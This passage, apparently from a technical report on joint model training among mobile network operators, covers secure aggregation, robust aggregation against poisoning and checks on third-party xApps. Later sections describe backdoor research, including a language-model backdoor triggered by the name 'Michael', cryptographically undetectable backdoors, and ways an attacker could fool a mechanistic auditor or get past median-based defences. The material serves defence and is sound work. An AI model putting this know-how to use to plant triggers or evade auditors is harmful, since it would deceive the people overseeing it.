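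In multi-party computation, the companies split their data instead. A could split a load of 60 into 85 and −25 and give one part to each of two servers, while B splits a load of 40 into 12 and 28. One server adds its parts to get 97, the other gets 3, and the two results add up to the total load of 100. Neither server can work out either company's load unless the two servers share their parts. Adharapurapu and colleagues suggest that operators could use such methods to find shared coverage gaps or map interference without showing each other their measurements.

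In multi-party computation, additions are fast, but comparisons, such as finding which cell has more room, take several exchanges of messages. If a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds between two data centres, a calculation with 100 exchanges takes a second. Training needs far more exchanges than running a finished model, so according to the report, the method is more practical for making forecasts or combining updates than for training a whole model.

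### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read. D could run the aggregation there. A would first check an attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running. If that software matches the program the operators approved, A would send its update encrypted so that only that program can read it.

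The calculation then runs on unencrypted numbers, so it avoids the overhead of homomorphic encryption. But A has to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server hardware with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker has to connect a device to the server's memory, which D could do in its own data centre. If the operators want to guard against D, an independent company should host the machine.

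### What is fast enough for a RIC

One refresh step in fully homomorphic encryption can take up an xApp's entire 1-second limit. Even without refresh steps, a forecast from a fully connected model with a million parameters takes about a million multiplications, or nearly three hours at 10 milliseconds each. Packing 4,000 numbers into each encrypted message would cut the time to about 2.5 seconds, which is still too slow for an xApp but fine for an rApp that updates its policy every 15 minutes. At that speed, one pass through A's 6,000 training samples would take over four hours, not counting the calculations that adjust the parameters.

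| Task | Time available | Realistic protection | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a handover target in an xApp | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Protected hardware; limited homomorphic encryption for a very short formula | Fully homomorphic encryption; multi-party computation with many exchanges |
| Setting a load-balancing policy in an rApp | Minutes to hours | Protected hardware; limited homomorphic encryption; multi-party computation for small models | Large models under full encryption |
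| Combining updates after a training round | Usually hours | Secure aggregation; noise; encrypted addition; protected hardware | Little, since the task is mostly addition |
| Training a whole model on encrypted data | Hours to days | Small models only | Large or frequently retrained models |

An encrypted forecast also has to go back to the holder of the private key before the xApp can act on it, which adds delay. In practice, D will use readable measurements for live steering, and A will have to rely on limits on what it sends and how long D keeps the data.

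For the joint forecast, secure aggregation is the best starting point because it adds little overhead and hides each operator's update from D. If E leaves, A can calculate B's update from the shared model and its own data, and neither encryption nor protected hardware will prevent this. D could take E's place by training on its own cells and contributing a masked update. A would then learn only the sum of B's and D's updates, as long as D does not share its own update with A.

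## Guarding joint training against faulty or dishonest participants

Secure aggregation hides the operators' updates from D, so D cannot tell when one of them is wrong. Plain averaging does not limit how far a single value can pull the result, so one faulty machine can skew the joint model by any amount, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out.

### Three causes of a bad update

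A participant's data collection can break without any bad intent. After a software upgrade, E's equipment might report load as a fraction instead of a percentage, or fill gaps in the record with zeros. E would then run the training correctly, but on wrong data. It has no reason to hide the fault and will usually want to hear about it, because its own forecasts get worse too.

A free rider wants the joint model without gathering data or training on it. It can return the shared model unchanged, or with a little noise added, and claim a large sample count. If A, which has 60% of the weight, did this, each round would move the model only 40% as far as B and E alone would move it, and the model would learn nothing from A's cells.

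In a poisoning attack, a participant deliberately falsifies its measurements, its labels or the finished update to make the joint model worse, either everywhere or in chosen cases. B, for instance, might profit from a model that forecasts A's border cells badly. A backdoored model works normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular sequence of load values. The attacker may also be an outsider. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of Open RAN data, describes attackers who use a network of hijacked phones to falsify the measurements that phones report. An operator that trains on those measurements unknowingly sends a poisoned update.

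D should help E repair a broken counter, but renegotiate if E is free riding and exclude E if it is poisoning the training. An unusual value in an update rarely shows which problem D faces, so D needs other evidence before accusing anyone.

### What 3GPP checks at admission

3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), the security specification for 5G, adds an authorisation check to the core network's procedure for joint training:

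1. Each participant registers its vendor, its role and the analytics it can train for. For each type of analytics, it also lists the vendors it is willing to work with.
2. The aggregator registers its own vendor and role, then asks the network's register of functions for an access token.
3. The register checks that the aggregator's vendor is on the participant's list, then issues the token.
4. The aggregator sends the token with its request, and the participant verifies it before joining.

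These checks mostly protect the participant from an unauthorised aggregator. 3GPP calls the participant's own authorisation "implicit", because a participant can join only if the aggregator selects it. The lists also name vendors, not operators. If A and B both bought their training functions from the same vendor, the list could not tell them apart, so a group of competing operators needs its own list of companies.

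None of these steps examines an update. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) recognised the wider problem that a function can no longer be assumed trustworthy once its internal data are corrupted, even if it passed authentication and authorisation. But the study ended without any standards work on detecting functions that behave abnormally.

Protecting the connection doesn't stop B from sending false results either. vivo's *Clean Up for TR 33.784* (2024), a draft the phone maker submitted to 3GPP, warns that without integrity protection an attacker could forge the intermediate results of vertical training in transit. The specification now requires the core network's existing protections for this traffic. They stop an outsider from altering B's results, but false results from B itself still arrive intact and correctly authenticated.

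Careful admission is still worthwhile because it keeps strangers out. If each operator also signs its updates, D can later prove which operator sent each one.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it might send anything, whether through a fault or on purpose. Robust aggregation rules limit such a participant's influence by comparing the participants' updates with one another.

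For a single parameter, put the n values in order, v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ. The median is the middle value, vₘ with m = (n + 1)/2, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest values and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (vₖ₊₁ + … + vₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

An aggregator applies either rule to each parameter separately. Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, compares whole updates instead. If at most f of the n participants are bad, the score of update uᵢ is

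s(i) = Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where j runs over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to uᵢ. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and throws the rest away. That wastes a lot of honest work, so Multi-Krum, one of the defences covered in the benchmark *SoK* (2025), averages the m updates with the lowest scores.

Suppose five operators train together and return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 20 for the parameter that describes how fast a cell fills. The mean is 4.84, which is far from all five values. The median and the trimmed mean with k = 1 are both 1.1. Under Krum with f = 1, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.02, while 20 scores about 711.

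Now replace the 20 with an honest 3.0 from a rural operator whose few cells fill quickly when a festival crowd arrives.

| Rule | Result if the fifth value is 20 | Result if the fifth value is 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.84 | 1.44 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 |

The robust rules give the same results as before, so they discard the rural operator's experience just as they discarded the error. Its cells gain 30 points of load in ten minutes, but the joint model forecasts a gain of about 11. The plain mean would have forecast 14.4, which is also poor, but the operator would have had some influence on it. The formal guarantees don't cover this case. The 2018 analysis, for example, assumes that all the machines' samples come from one distribution, which isn't true when operators have different kinds of customers.

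Engineers can often distinguish the two values even when the formulas provide no way to do so. A rate of 20 points a minute is implausible because it would fill an empty cell in five minutes, while 3.0 is unusual but believable. A fixed limit of 5 would therefore reject the error and keep the rural operator's value. For parameters without such a clear meaning, D can limit the length of the whole update by multiplying any update longer than C by C/‖uᵢ‖.

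Robust rules can also miss a careful attacker. The usual reason for using the median, given in *FedLAD* (2025), is that malicious models tend to lie some distance from it. But in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed that small, consistent changes within the normal spread of honest updates can get past such defences. The more the honest operators' updates differ, the more room an attacker has to hide changes among them. A free rider is even harder to catch this way, because a model returned unchanged often sits near the middle of the group, where Krum might select it.

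### Why three operators are too few

No aggregation rule can protect joint training when half the participants are bad. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, proved that their method tolerates q bad machines out of m as long as 2(1 + ε)q ≤ m, where ε is a small positive constant. Tolerating one bad participant therefore requires a group of at least three. Krum requires at least five, because its guarantee holds only when n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of bad ones. Network-sharing agreements often have two to four participants, which is too few for Krum's guarantee.

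| Participants, one of them bad | Median, or trimmed mean where k = 1 is possible | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The median equals the mean, so there is no protection | The formula asks for −1 neighbours |
| 3 | The result stays between the two honest values | There are no neighbours to compare, so every score is 0 |
| 4 | The result stays within the range of the honest values | One neighbour decides, so a bad update can win by sitting beside an honest one |
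| 5 | The result stays within the range of the honest values | The smallest group with a guarantee |

With four members, a dishonest operator can easily exploit Krum. If A, B and E return 0.50, 0.80 and 2.00, the fourth operator can send 2.05. The closest pair is then 2.00 and 2.05, so Krum picks one of them, and the model forecasts that A's cells fill at least four times as fast as they really do.

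With only A, B and E, the median is 0.80, which is exactly B's value. A and E therefore learn a rival's value, and their own data affect the result only by falling on either side of it. The median also ignores sample counts, so A's 6,000 samples count no more than E's 1,000.

The operators could raise the number of participants by entering each region separately. With three regions each, they would have nine participants, three of them controlled by a dishonest operator. This just satisfies Krum's condition, since 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. But the share of bad participants is still one in three, and regions of the same company probably resemble each other more than they resemble a competitor's. The contract would also have to fix the number of regions, or one company could gain votes by adding more.

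Published defences mostly address much larger groups. *FIDELIS* (2025) tested its defence on an image task with 50, 100 and 150 participants and found it robust when up to 35% were malicious. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) simulated 20 to 100 participants. In the rural district, a single bad operator is 33% of the group, and D cannot learn what is normal from the other two.

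### Test data, contribution scores and contracts

If D has trusted test data, it can judge an update without comparing it with the others. It runs each operator's model on measurements with known outcomes and looks for a sudden rise in error. This works even with two participants, and it also exposes a free rider whose model never improves on the one it received.

The difficulty is agreeing on the test data. If the data come from A's cells, an honest update from E looks harmful. Each operator should contribute data from some of its cells, and D should report the results for each company's cells separately. A and B would have to let D keep these measurements longer than traffic steering requires, with each company's measurements hidden from the other. Cell-level averages are the safest choice under the privacy rules. A test set also won't reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

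Contribution scoring quantifies what each participant adds. The simplest method compares the joint model with and without that participant. In the averaging example, the shared value was 0.74 with E and 0.60 without it. The table shows how far each of these values is from the right value for each operator's cells.

| Test cells | Gap with E | Gap without E |
|---|---|---|
| A's (0.50) | 0.24 | 0.10 |
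| B's (0.80) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| E's (2.00) | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| Average weighted by samples | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.52 | 0.57 |

E makes the model worse under sample weighting but better under equal weighting, even though E's data are the same in both rows. A score of this kind therefore depends partly on a decision about whose customers matter, and the operators should agree on the weights before they base payments on it.

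Scores can also adjust each participant's weight in training. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) multiplies each participant's sample count nₖ by a reputation rₖ, giving it a weight of nₖrₖ / Σⱼ nⱼrⱼ. If A and B have a reputation of 1 and E has 0.5, E's weight falls from 10% to about 5.3%. This is gentler than discarding an update, but an honest, unusual operator could be stuck with a low weight. The low weight makes the joint model fit that operator's cells worse, and if reputation depends on agreement with the model, the operator's reputation falls further. A patient attacker can also behave well until it has a good reputation and then attack.

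*FL-OA* (2026) has an outside auditor run these tests and assumes that the auditor follows the rules because it is regulated by law and has a reputation to protect. This assumption is reasonable for a company with no stake in the district, but less so for D.

A contract can cover what tests miss. It should require each operator to report known data faults promptly, keep a record of its training runs and let the auditor inspect that record. The record is probably the best evidence against a free rider. The contract should also set out what happens when an update fails a test. A sensible procedure is to leave the update out of that round, ask the operator for an explanation, have the auditor check the source data, and apply penalties only if the auditor finds a breach. Rejection by a median or Krum should never count as a breach by itself, because that would fine the rural operator for its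 honest update of 3.0.

### Inspecting updates that D cannot see

All of these tests need the individual updates, and secure aggregation gives D only their sum. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) lists the aggregator's reduced ability to audit abnormal updates among the weaknesses of federated learning in Open RAN. In the five-operator example, D would see a total of 24.2 and might suspect a problem, but could not tell which operator's value caused it. A modest attack would produce a total that looks as ordinary as the 7.2 D would see with the honest value of 3.0.

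Computing contribution scores undoes the masking altogether, because to score E, D needs one total with E's update and one without it. In the earlier masking example, these totals were 9 and 11, so D can subtract 11 from 9 to get E's secret update, −2.

Cryptographic proofs can partly solve this problem, as in RoFL, a system that Hidde Lycklama and colleagues published in 2023. Each operator sends D a commitment, a sealed version of its update that D cannot read and the operator cannot change later. The operator also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows D that the sealed numbers lie within agreed limits without revealing the numbers. D can then reject any update that breaks the limits and add up the rest.

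With limits of 0 and 5, the value 20 fails and the rural operator's 3.0 passes, but so does a false 3.0. The proof restricts the damage one operator can do, but only loosely in a small group. One of five equally weighted operators can still move the mean by up to 1 point a minute, and one of three by up to 1.67. If the average is weighted by samples, A can move it by 3. This kind of proof also does not show that the operator did any training, since a free rider's unchanged model would pass, or that the data came from real cells, the sample count is correct and the update contains no backdoor.

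If the operators accept the risks of protected hardware, a program running inside it could read every update, run the tests and release only the joint model and the name of any operator whose update failed.

For the rural district, a pilot without masks is probably the best compromise. The operators would train on old, heavily averaged data that they don't mind showing to D or an auditor. D would learn how much honest updates differ and could set sensible limits. When training moved to current data, the operators would switch to masked updates with proofs, and D would test only the joint model on each company's cells.

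### What poisoning experiments have found

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) studies a task similar to the district's load forecast. The attacker adds fake base stations to the joint training and sends false traffic through them, which damaged forecasts on real traffic data from Milan. The most effective defence tested estimates percentiles for the model parameters and trims a varying number of extreme values. Because the attack depends on getting fake stations admitted, checking who may join and how many votes each company has would block the simplest version.

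*BRFID* (2026) tested a jointly trained network intrusion detector with three participants, the right number for a sharing agreement. One participant flipped the labels on up to 60% of its data, and the joint model's accuracy stayed stable without any defence. The accuracy of the attacker's own model fell from 0.9996 to 0.8433, so an aggregator that can test each model separately could easily identify the attacker. If the attacker runs the test itself, it can report a false figure. The result offers three operators only limited reassurance, because label flipping is a crude attack and the task was easy, with all three participants scoring above 0.999 before the attack. The joint model was also an ensemble, in which two honest members can presumably outvote the third.

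El-Hajj reports that the 32% energy saving in his simulated Open RAN held up when poisoning compromised 15% of the participants. The paper elsewhere describes this as 15% data corruption, which is a different and possibly much weaker attack. Under either description, one dishonest operator among three would be a third of the total, more than twice the share tested.

Other work on Open RAN has not yet tested joint training against faulty or dishonest participants. *Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN* (2026) trained an attack detector jointly and reached an accuracy of 94.89%, but it states that its results do not demonstrate resistance to poisoned updates or backdoors. An operator should ask for a test of that resistance before relying on such a detector, because a participant who poisoned it could make it miss their attacks.

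### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Most of these experiments describe an attack in terms of the share of bad participants or bad data, which assumes that more clean data dilutes the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the opposite can happen.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, the model called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Pictures without the patch almost never fooled the model.

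The effect was even stronger in a language model. The poisoned data consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model wrote while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request that produced them mentioned the name Michael. Training on these lists alone had no visible effect. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't.

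Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects, and the model mostly learns to associate the strange behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task, which lack both the trigger and the behaviour, make the model associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. This works only if the clean data resemble the poisoned data, and in the German experiment the effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

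This weakens a check that D's auditor might well rely on, training a model on B's data alone to see whether it misbehaves. The model could pass, and A's and E's honest data could then supply the contrast that completes the backdoor. It is not known whether this happens in federated learning. Clarke and colleagues trained single models on mixed datasets, while operators train separately and average the results. That difference could weaken the effect or leave it intact. The risk is more direct if C builds its starting model from several customers' pooled data.

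D should therefore test the joint model as well as each contribution, and repeat the tests whenever an operator joins, even if the newcomer's data are clean. It should also keep earlier versions of the model so that, if someone finds a backdoor later, D can identify the round in which it appeared and return to the version before it.

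## Checking a third-party model before it is admitted

Before D lets vendor C's traffic-steering xApp move phones between cells, it has to decide whether the model inside is good enough. The operators know whose cells supplied the data for the joint forecast, but C's model arrives already trained, and D may not know what data C used or how C trained it. D can run six checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

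| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature on the package | C issued the package, and nobody has changed it since | Anything C signed, including code that an intruder added earlier |
| 2. Lists of components and training data | No listed component has a known security hole, and the training data resemble the district | The lists may be incomplete or untrue |
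| 3. Conformance tests | The xApp exchanges messages correctly with the RIC | The decisions inside those messages |
| 4. Laboratory or simulated network | The model decides well in the situations tested | Rare situations, hidden triggers, differences between the simulator and the real network |
| 5. Running beside the live system without acting | The model copes with D's real measurements and meets its deadlines | The effects of its own actions |
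| 6. Limited release | Its actions work on a few cells | Other cells, other seasons, rare events |

### What O-RAN specifications and test centres require

The O-RAN specifications are strongest on the first two checks. According to O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026), vendors must sign their applications, and the management system must validate the signature. Every software delivery must also include a signed software bill of materials, which lists the software's components. If someone discovers a security hole in a library, D can use this list to see whether C's xApp contains that library.

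The mandatory requirements for AI include model integrity, prevention of data poisoning, adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) and explainable models. These are mostly goals, so D still needs a way to check whether C has met them. Katsis and colleagues found the same weakness in the alliance's technical report on AI security, which gives no guidance on vetting the source of training data or detecting tampering in a model's internal logic. They suggest that vendors supply benchmark datasets and a description of their training data. D should run C's benchmarks but also keep a test set that C has never seen, because C could have tuned the model to the benchmarks.

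The rules are changing quickly. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) describes a first specification for application packages, checks on the other software and models that a model depends on, and a requirement to verify an application's authenticity when the operator loads it into the management system. It also lists new tests of how rApps request model training and deployment. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) adds requirements to prevent unauthorised installation and handle failed updates. O-RAN ALLIANCE published another 66 documents in October 2026, so D should check the current versions before writing a contract.

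The alliance's security group has proposed an independent check for xApps. As Katsis and colleagues describe it, C would send its package to a trusted service provider, which would verify the signature, the format and the xApp's behaviour. The management system would then sign the package and add it to a catalogue. When the xApp started, the RIC would check the signatures of both C and the service provider. The proposal was not yet part of the standard when they wrote, and it did not define the behavioural test, the part D needs most.

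Test centres mainly examine interfaces. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Overview of OTIC and O-RAN Certification and Badging Program* (2024) limits certificates and badges to products that represent network functions, such as a RIC or a distributed unit, which seems to exclude an xApp on its own. Digital Catapult, which runs a UK test centre, likewise offers to certify individual components for interface and protocol conformance. The security certificate introduced in July 2026 covers only the radio unit. A certified RIC therefore gives D some assurance that C's requests will reach the base station correctly, but no assurance that the requests are sensible.

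Operators can add their own tests. Deutsche Telekom, for example, set the requirements for a test at the i14y Lab of an rApp from AirHop Communications, using equipment from several vendors. The rApp assigns the identifiers that phones use to tell neighbouring cells apart, and it earned a silver badge from TIP, an industry group. D could set the requirements for a similar test, with its own definition of a good handover.

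A small neutral host may not be able to demand all the evidence it wants from a vendor at once. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* proposes onboarding levels that combine secure development practices, the component list and a record of how the vendor built the software. With the build record, an auditor can compare the delivered program with the source code and build steps that were supposed to produce it, which a signature alone does not allow.

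### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose D tests the xApp in 3,000 independent situations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. D can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

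*On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) examines a controller that sends the base station a new configuration every 250 milliseconds, or 345,600 times a day. At that rate, D's bound of 0.1% allows about 346 failures a day. If D had seen one failure in its 3,000 tests, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, or 546 failures a day.

To show with the same confidence that the xApp fails at most once a day, D would need about 1.04 million tests without a failure. A simulator could easily produce that many, which equals three days of decisions at live speed. But decisions 250 milliseconds apart face almost the same situation, so they are not independent. If conditions change meaningfully only every five minutes, three days contain 864 independent situations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.35%. D would learn more from testing varied days, cells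 and faults than from a longer run on one ordinary week.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If 1% of live decisions arise in conditions that D never tested, such as a festival or a power cut, the tests give no bound on the failure rate in those conditions. In the worst case, all of those decisions fail, which adds 3,456 failures a day.

The tester should define failure before testing a third-party model. For example, it could count as a failure if the model moves a phone to a cell that is over 90% full when a better one was available. Otherwise the supplier can argue afterwards that each bad result wasn't a failure. If the supplier repairs the model after a failed test, the tester needs new test cases, because passing the old ones may show only that the supplier has fixed those cases.

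### Trials on the live network

In shadow mode, the xApp receives live measurements and makes decisions, but D records its requests and blocks them. This reveals faults that laboratory tests can miss, such as gaps in the data, a counter in the wrong unit or a deadline missed at busy times. D can also compare the requests with what its existing software did.

However, shadow mode can't show what the xApp's actions would have done. Suppose the xApp sends a request to move 40 phones out of a full cell. D doesn't carry it out, so the next measurements still show a full cell and the xApp repeats the request. In service, the first move might have solved the problem or overloaded the neighbouring cell. D can replay the recorded requests in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts the network's response.

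A limited release, also called a canary release, runs the xApp on a few cells, where D can see its real effects and switch back at once. This is slow on rural cells because they carry few calls. If 0.5% of calls normally drop, D needs about 86,000 calls with the xApp and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.6%. Three cells with 2,000 calls a day each would take about 29 days to supply both groups. D should include at least one busy cell. It should also avoid switching on another new xApp during the trial, because the two could conflict and D would not know which one caused the change. D has to keep monitoring the xApp after full release, since the network will change.

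### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can cover situations that D would not think to test. An engineer specifies a property, and a program called a solver either proves that the property holds for every input in a given range or finds an input that violates it. The solver needs the model's parameters because it analyzes the model's internal calculations.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, write such properties as a comparison between two runs of the same controller. If π(x) is the controller's action for input x, and s is a small change to that input, a robustness property requires

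|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d for every x in the operating range and every s between −ε and ε

A small measurement error should never change an action by more than a set limit, d. The check also covers whether actions change in a sensible direction. For example, a controller should not give a slice much less capacity because the slice's radio signal got worse.

The researchers tested a controller called CMARS, which divides radio capacity between slices. It takes 19 inputs, including signal quality, free capacity and recent breaches of service targets, each scaled to between 0 and 1. One version has two layers of 32 neurons and chooses among 30 levels of capacity. The researchers allowed each input to change by up to 0.01 and set a tolerance of 16 units. Because "whichever action scores highest" is hard to handle directly in a solver, they split the robustness property into 210 smaller checks. Each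 check tests whether any permitted pair of inputs could produce one particular forbidden pair of actions.

In one case, changing the inputs by only 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29 in a lightly loaded network with few devices and no recent breaches. In a busier network, a small change cut the allocation from 9 units to 1 in a version with 15 levels. The first jump might harm nobody because the network had capacity to spare, but the second could leave a slice short when it needs capacity. Either could make a controller swing back and forth on ordinary measurement noise, or let an attacker gain a large allocation with a tiny false report. Random tests would be unlikely to find such pairs of nearly identical inputs.

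Verification scales badly because each neuron of the type used here is either off or on, and the solver may have to consider the combinations of these states. Two copies of the 64-neuron network have 128 neurons, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them in large groups, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network. For the two-layer versions of CMARS, one of the three solvers answered every question within the limit of ten minutes per question. With a third layer, it ran out of time on some questions. When that happens, D has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

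Zangooei and colleagues also tested two versions of a video-streaming controller, one with about 103,000 parameters and one with 27,000. The two performed almost equally well in training, but about 45% fewer questions went unanswered for the smaller one. D could therefore ask C for the smallest model that meets its performance target. It should also repeat the proofs after every update, because some properties that held for this controller failed after more training.

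Verification is also harder when a controller makes repeated decisions, because each action changes the network and therefore the next input. Soundrarajan and colleagues point out that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. A controller with 30 options that acts every 250 milliseconds can follow 810,000 different sequences in one second. The solver would also need an accurate model of how the network responds to each action.

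Zangooei and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their properties cover every input in the range, regardless of how the network reached it. A proven limit on a single decision therefore holds at every step. But a series of acceptable decisions can add up to a bad result. For example, an xApp might move a phone to a neighbouring cell because that cell is emptier, then move it back a second later for the same reason. A useless controller that always chooses the same action would also pass the robustness test. D therefore needs performance tests as well as proofs.

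Another approach is to build verification into training. *Canopy* (2024) does this for software that controls how fast computers send data, and reports that controllers trained only for performance can break important requirements in the worst case. C is better placed than D to do this, so D could make a list of proven properties part of the purchase contract.

### Looking for the reasons behind a decision

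Two models can pass the same tests for different reasons. One may hand a phone over because the neighbouring cell has a stronger signal, while another relies on a pattern that happened to accompany strong signals in its training data. The second may fail when that pattern changes. In July 2026, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, proposed mechanistic auditing, which examines a model's internal calculations to tell such cases apart. It has three steps:

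1. The auditor locates the internal features that correspond to rules in the 3GPP specifications. A short program labels each test scenario according to whether a rule's condition holds. For example, a common handover rule requires the neighbour's signal to exceed the current cell's by a set margin. With a margin of 3 decibels, signals of −95 and −99 meet the condition. The auditor then looks for features that are strongly active when the condition holds and weak when it does not.
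2. The auditor removes those features and checks whether the decisions change. Removing many features harms almost any model, so the auditor also removes the same number at random for comparison. The auditor then removes the features for one rule alone, to check that the damage falls mainly on the decisions that the rule governs.
3. In service, the auditor checks each decision. If the condition holds but its features are inactive, the model has used a shortcut, even if its answer is right. If the features are active but the decision contradicts them, the model has recognised the condition and failed to act on it.

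To find the features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers passing between the model's layers as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied the method to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which they had adapted to answer questions about recorded 4G signalling. Of 5,000 questions, they used 500 to adapt the model, 3,500 to train the autoencoder and 1,000 to test the result.

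The first step found features for 12 of 15 concepts. The other three described the type of deployment, such as the network's setting, and did not determine the answers. The second step removed 58 features linked to handovers, which cut accuracy on handover questions from 96% to 0% and accuracy on other questions by 8.5 percentage points. Removing 58 random features changed each accuracy by less than 2 points. The effect was similarly selective in a second language model, Gemma-2-2B.

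This is good evidence that the model needs those features to answer handover questions, but weaker evidence that it applies the handover rule correctly, since a model can depend on a signal and still use it badly. Overall, the adapted model answered only 59.2% of the test questions correctly. In each of eight models, between 45% and 52% of features matched some concept, even though two of the models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. D therefore can't treat the presence of the right features as a sign of competence.

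The experiment also covered only the first two steps in full. Jiang and colleagues judged recorded questions one at a time and have not measured how often real decisions use shortcuts or how often a shortcut leads to a wrong decision. Without these figures, D can't predict how many alarms would point to real faults. An attacker who knows which features the auditor reads could keep them active while the model bases its decisions on something else.

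The biggest obstacle for C's xApp is the type of model. Jiang and colleagues limit the method to language models and exclude the models common in the RAN, which use regression, decision trees or trial-and-error learning. C's load forecaster is probably one of these. The method also needs access to the model's internal activations, which C may refuse to give because the activations could help a competitor copy the design. Mechanistic auditing might suit a language model that advises engineers or plans configuration changes, but D can't rely on it today to decide whether to admit a typical xApp.

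### Backdoors that an auditor cannot detect

Ordinary tests are poor at finding even simple backdoors. Suppose C's model misbehaves only after four particular load readings in a row, each rounded to one of 100 values. There are 100 million such sequences, so 3,000 random tests have a 0.003% chance of including the right one. An auditor with the model's parameters can search more cleverly, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that even that auditor would miss some backdoors.

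Their first result concerns an auditor who can only query the model. The attacker takes any model and adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the auditor would have to forge one to find an input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof therefore assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the auditor has realistic computing time.

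In the second result, the auditor sees the architecture, the parameters and the training data. The result applies to certain methods that pass the input through randomly chosen functions and train only the last layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure but draws the supposedly random functions from a distribution with a secret pattern. For one such method, the proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish the tampered functions from properly drawn ones, assuming that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard.

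The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible but does not measure how common they are. The full-access result does not cover every kind of neural network. Someone who reads the parameters of an ordinary network might notice an added signature check, though other researchers have since hidden cryptographic triggers in the weights of language models.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replied that this kind of secrecy is impossible if the attacker works only through the labels of poisoned training data. To install the backdoor, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Experiments on four language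 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a hard cryptographic problem.

This result is of limited help to D. The proof gives the defender examples of working triggers, which D would normally not have before an attack. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. Most importantly, it excludes attackers who control the randomness of training or write the parameters directly. C can do both, as can a dishonest participant in federated learning. Kaneko's result is more relevant to an outsider who corrupts some of the labels in C's training data.

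D can also make a trigger harder to deliver by rounding every load figure to the nearest percentage point before the xApp reads it. A typical digital signature has 512 bits, which an attacker could hide in the last eight bits of 64 measurements, and rounding would erase them. It would not stop the four-reading trigger, which uses only coarse values. In 2024, Goldwasser and other co-authors showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without first detecting it, but their method works only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical form, such as a nearly linear function. Cell load during a festival is unlikely to follow such a form.

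### Proving which model is running

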